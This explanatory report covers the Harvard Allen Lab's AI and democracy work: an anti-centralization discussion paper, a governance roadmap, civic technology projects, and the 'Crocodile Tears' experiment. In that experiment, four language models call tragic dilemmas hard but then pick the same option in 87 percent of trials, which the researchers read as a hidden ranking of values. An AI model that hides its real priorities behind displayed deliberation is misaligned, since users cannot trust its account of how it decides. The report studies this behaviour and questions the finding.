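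- "next-generation deliberation", or new ways for people to discuss public decisions

Allen led the network. The announcement also named Allison Stanger, Shlomit Wagman, the economist Glen Weyl and the security expert Bruce Schneier. By January 2024 the lab was calling the network its own, so the network probably moved with Allen in the summer of 2023.

The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy* page lists 27 members and three graduate students, mostly from universities but also from companies such as Microsoft and Meta. One member, Anna Lewis, worked on genetic ancestry for the JHD, so the network still has a connection to the genetics project that isn't visible in the lab's own membership list.

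A 2024 paper from the network adds to the short list of the lab's known funders, acknowledging support from the Omidyar Network Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, Microsoft and the Ash Center. Microsoft has an interest in how governments regulate AI, though the network's members had criticized the company before.

### "How AI Fails Us"

The network's outlook predates its name. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a discussion paper from the JHD and the Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, set it out a year before the release of ChatGPT. Allen and Weyl were among the paper's seven authors. The paper attributed three commitments to the research program of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, and argued against each.

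AI researchers measured progress by whether a machine could match people at a task. The paper argued that this competition with humans led companies to replace workers and neglect tools that would create new work. Its evidence was mostly economic. From 1947 to 1987, technology created new tasks for American workers about as fast as it displaced old ones, but afterward it displaced tasks faster than it created them. The paper cited an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality. It also acknowledged that this automation didn't use the tools people now call AI, so the figures support a worry about AI only by analogy.

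The program aimed to build autonomous machines that work without human input. The paper argued that intelligence is social, because people solve problems by communicating and by drawing on what others have learned. It also argued that autonomous systems are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want when a system optimizes it hard enough. Alignment research tries to prevent this failure, but the paper favored avoiding much of it by building limited systems closely tied to human institutions.

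Developing ever larger AI systems puts a lot of money under the control of very few people. The authors' main example was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. They compared the capital per employee with what the Soviet planning agency controlled in 1975. Some of the authors worked for Microsoft themselves.

As an alternative, they wanted governments and funders to support many smaller approaches that complement human abilities and let people help set goals. Their examples included Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation.

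Later developments have undercut the paper's doubts about general AI. The paper found little support for the idea of intelligence as a general ability, and predicted that different designs would be far better at different tasks. General-purpose models have since become very good at programming, mathematics, science and writing, largely through the concentrated investment that the paper called wasteful. The paper also praised Copilot, a programming assistant, as a contrast to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, but Copilot originally ran on a descendant of GPT-3. The same model can help a worker or replace one, so the outcome depends on how companies use it as well as on what researchers build.

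The economic argument is still unsettled. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, Acemoglu (2026) grants that AI is developing at a "breakneck pace" and cites a study in which programmers with Copilot worked up to 56 percent faster, but he calls the overall results mixed. In August 2026 he was still arguing for AI that complements people, which he told Fortune (2026) had been his "bugbear for almost two decades."

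The argument about power holds whether or not AI works. If anything, it is stronger when AI works, since companies can then replace more workers and gain more influence over everyone else. The authors also doubted promises to share the wealth later, because the companies making them were doing little to share power in the meantime. That objection still applies if the models improve. The original paper argued that centralized general AI was a poor bet and that it would give a few people too much control. The lab has mainly developed the second argument.

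### A roadmap for governing AI

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues published the fullest statement of the lab's AI policy, *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, in January 2024. They reviewed the approaches of China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and objected to treating governance as "merely a reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending enterprise". They published a journal version in 2025, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author.

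The paper's main example of a useful but too narrow approach is the EU's AI Act. The act sorts uses of AI by risk, so software for ranking job applicants faces stricter rules than most other software. The paper identifies three gaps in the act. It often misses harms from making the technology, such as poor working conditions and damage to the climate. It doesn't ban some dangerous uses, including facial recognition systems linked to human rights abuses. It lacks a strategy for noticing new dangers as models become more powerful.

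The paper also calls for addressing both the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and the possibility that it could threaten humanity's existence. It treats this as an organizational problem in which existing agencies can handle the present harms while a new body watches for dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a government how to divide a limited budget between the two.

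Power-sharing liberalism comes in through a short chain of reasoning. Technology should help people flourish, and people need autonomy to flourish. Since autonomy, in Allen's theory, includes participation as well as private freedom, it requires democracy. It also requires enough economic security and opportunity to use that freedom. Most existing frameworks protect privacy and prevent discrimination, but they give little attention to participation. On the authors' view, a government therefore has six tasks:

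1. **Reduce harm** from making and using AI, including harm to whole societies.
2. **Watch for new capabilities** and keep humans in control of them. A regulator would license laboratories developing such models and set standards for testing.
3. **Stop bad actors**, for example those who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks.
4. **Steer toward public goods** by funding research that companies have little reason to pay for.
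5. **Bring expertise into government.** Universities would encourage technical graduates to spend part of their careers in national service, and agencies' AI teams would include people with training in ethics.
6. **Strengthen democracy's ability to steer technology** through election reform, civic education and better digital tools for government.

The first three tasks would fit into many AI policies. The others depend more on Allen's theory, especially the sixth, which connects AI to the rest of democracy renovation. The authors recommend ranked-choice voting and nonpartisan primaries partly because these might discourage negative campaigning, which AI could make much cheaper. The connection is plausible but indirect, and they also say political scientists should keep studying such reforms.

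The roadmap is in some tension with plurality. Licensing laboratories would give a central regulator more power. The roadmap also calls for a global commitment against the unregulated release of open-source models, although open models are one way to keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Safety may require this, but the roadmap doesn't fully work out the trade-off.

Some of the American details are out of date because the paper relies heavily on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The six tasks don't depend on the order.

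### Public AI and the political economy of AI

The roadmap calls on the US Department of Energy to invest in computing power that is independent of private companies. The lab's primer on public AI introduces the broader idea of AI systems provided in the public interest. According to the lab, such alternatives could offset the concentration of power in corporations. The lab also published a primer on reforming Section 230, the US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

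The lab also held a conference on the political economy of AI and published a collection of essays from it. The contributors ask who has power over AI and how it could serve the public better. Lab member Charlie Covit made a related argument after the "After Neoliberalism" conference, that an economy can produce abundance and still damage democracy if it takes away people's sense of purpose.

### An experiment on moral dilemmas

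Most of the lab's work on technology and AI is theory or policy. Its main experiment on AI models is *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025), which came out as a working paper in December 2025 and later in the journal *AI and Ethics*. *Crocodile Tears* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, with 15 trials per model (60 in total), each in a new conversation.

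Each trial included three kinds of choice, which the researchers took from an earlier psychology experiment on people:

- A **taboo trade-off** sets a moral value against an ordinary one, such as worker safety against higher profits. People usually find this easy.
- A **routine trade-off** involves only ordinary values, such as a job with better pay against one with a shorter commute.
- A **tragic trade-off** sets two moral values against each other. In one case, a chief executive can afford to improve worker safety or reduce pollution, but not both.

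People generally find tragic choices the hardest, then routine ones, then taboo ones. The models also rated taboo choices the easiest, but on average rated tragic and routine choices about equally difficult. The table gives each model's average difficulty ratings and the number of trials in which its ratings followed the human order.

| Model | Tragic | Taboo | Routine | Trials in the human order |
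|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 2.62 | 4.88 | 13 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 5 of 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 2.06 | 5.61 | 1 of 15 |
| All models | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 | 24 of 60 |

The title comes from what the models then chose. In the tragic cases they picked the same option in 52 of 60 trials (87 percent), although they had rated the choice as difficult. People in earlier studies split roughly evenly. The models preferred worker safety to reducing pollution, and flood prevention to vocational training. Hubbard and colleagues concluded that the models have a hidden ranking of values and only appear to struggle. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' announcement of the study, compared the pattern to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not let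 a human come to harm. But pollution harms people too, so the models may have put immediate dangers ahead of slower ones.

The researchers propose four dimensions of "ethical-moral intelligence": expertise (knowing about moral questions), sensitivity (noticing them), coherence (choosing in line with one's stated beliefs) and transparency (being open about one's values). In the Ash Center's *Q & A*, Hubbard explains that Andrei Stupu developed the underlying theory by combining experts' views, and that the team then removed the parts that require emotions. The experiment directly tested only sensitivity, but the researchers argue that the mismatch between the models' ratings and choices raises doubts about coherence and transparency.

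One reason to be cautious about the 87 percent figure is that running one model 15 times is more like asking one person the same question 15 times than asking 15 people. A person who finds a decision painful might still make it the same way every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that the difficulty was fake. Four models from different companies mostly agreed, which is more striking, but they may have learned from similar material.

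Some of the apparent moral preference might be a preference for whichever option came first. The models also chose the first option more often in the routine cases, picking it 26 times and the second three times, with 31 answers at the midpoint. The paper doesn't describe swapping the order of the options.

The researchers acknowledge that they used only a few standard dilemmas and no follow-up questions. Newer models have replaced all four versions, so the results are evidence about AI in spring 2025, not about current systems. Their practical suggestions depend less on the particular models. They want AI systems to tell users when values conflict, and perhaps to withhold a recommendation then. They also propose "badges" for specific moral competencies in place of a single benchmark score.

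### Digital tools for towns and elections

The lab's other question, how governments can use technology, has become more prominent since 2025. The lab uses the term "digital civic infrastructure" for the technology a government uses to inform, hear from and serve people. According to the Ash Center's *Digital Civic Infrastructure*, agencies receive more public comments than anyone can read, and residents struggle to find or understand the rules that affect them.

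Massachusetts is the lab's main testing ground for digital civic infrastructure. In October 2025 the lab published a framework for this infrastructure and reported on a workshop that it and the Bloomberg Center for Cities had held for technologists, researchers, and local and state officials. In 2026 it published *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts*, a study of how the state's municipalities use technology to engage residents, make decisions and deliver services. The lab calls the study the first comprehensive analysis of its kind.

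Most municipalities publish their budgets as PDFs, which are hard to search or compare. The Open Book project is a free, open-source alternative that towns can own and run themselves. It fits the lab's theory because a town can make its spending easier to follow without depending on a vendor.

The lab has also worked on the state's Open Meeting Law, which requires town boards and other public bodies to deliberate in public. This gets complicated online, where an email exchange among board members can count as deliberation. The lab has published a guide to using digital tools under the present law and a policy brief on modernizing it to allow tools that give more people access to government while protecting transparency.

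Some of the related work has little to do with AI. In September 2026 the lab published recommendations for preserving local cable access channels, which often broadcast public meetings and lose funding as people cancel cable. The lab also promotes a free course that teaches public officials how to use AI when consulting communities. Yen-Lin Huang, a 2025-26 policy fellow, wrote a case study of Taiwan's experiments with digital identity that protects privacy. "How AI Fails Us" had already presented Taiwan as a model.

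In late October 2026, Hillary Lehr wrote a field report on how campaigns were using AI in the midterm elections, how voters were using language models, and which AI policy issues had come up. A report like this can't establish whether these uses of AI changed any votes. After the election, the lab published a brief on what local ballot measures and the proposals of newly elected officials might mean for technology policy.

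### Does the lab do technical alignment research?

The lab doesn't appear to do technical alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Its publications don't include new training methods, studies of models' internal workings or techniques for controlling AI agents. *Crocodile Tears* comes closest, but it only tested how finished models answered questions, without trying to change the models or find out what inside them produced the answers.

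This is partly a difference of outlook. "How AI Fails Us" describes alignment research as a way to reduce the harm from autonomous AI, but warns that it could also make pursuing such AI look more legitimate. The lab mainly studies who holds power over AI and how governments use it. These questions would matter even if alignment were solved, because a perfectly obedient system could still serve only its owners. But the roadmap also asks regulators to keep humans in control of new capabilities, which would require methods the lab isn't developing.
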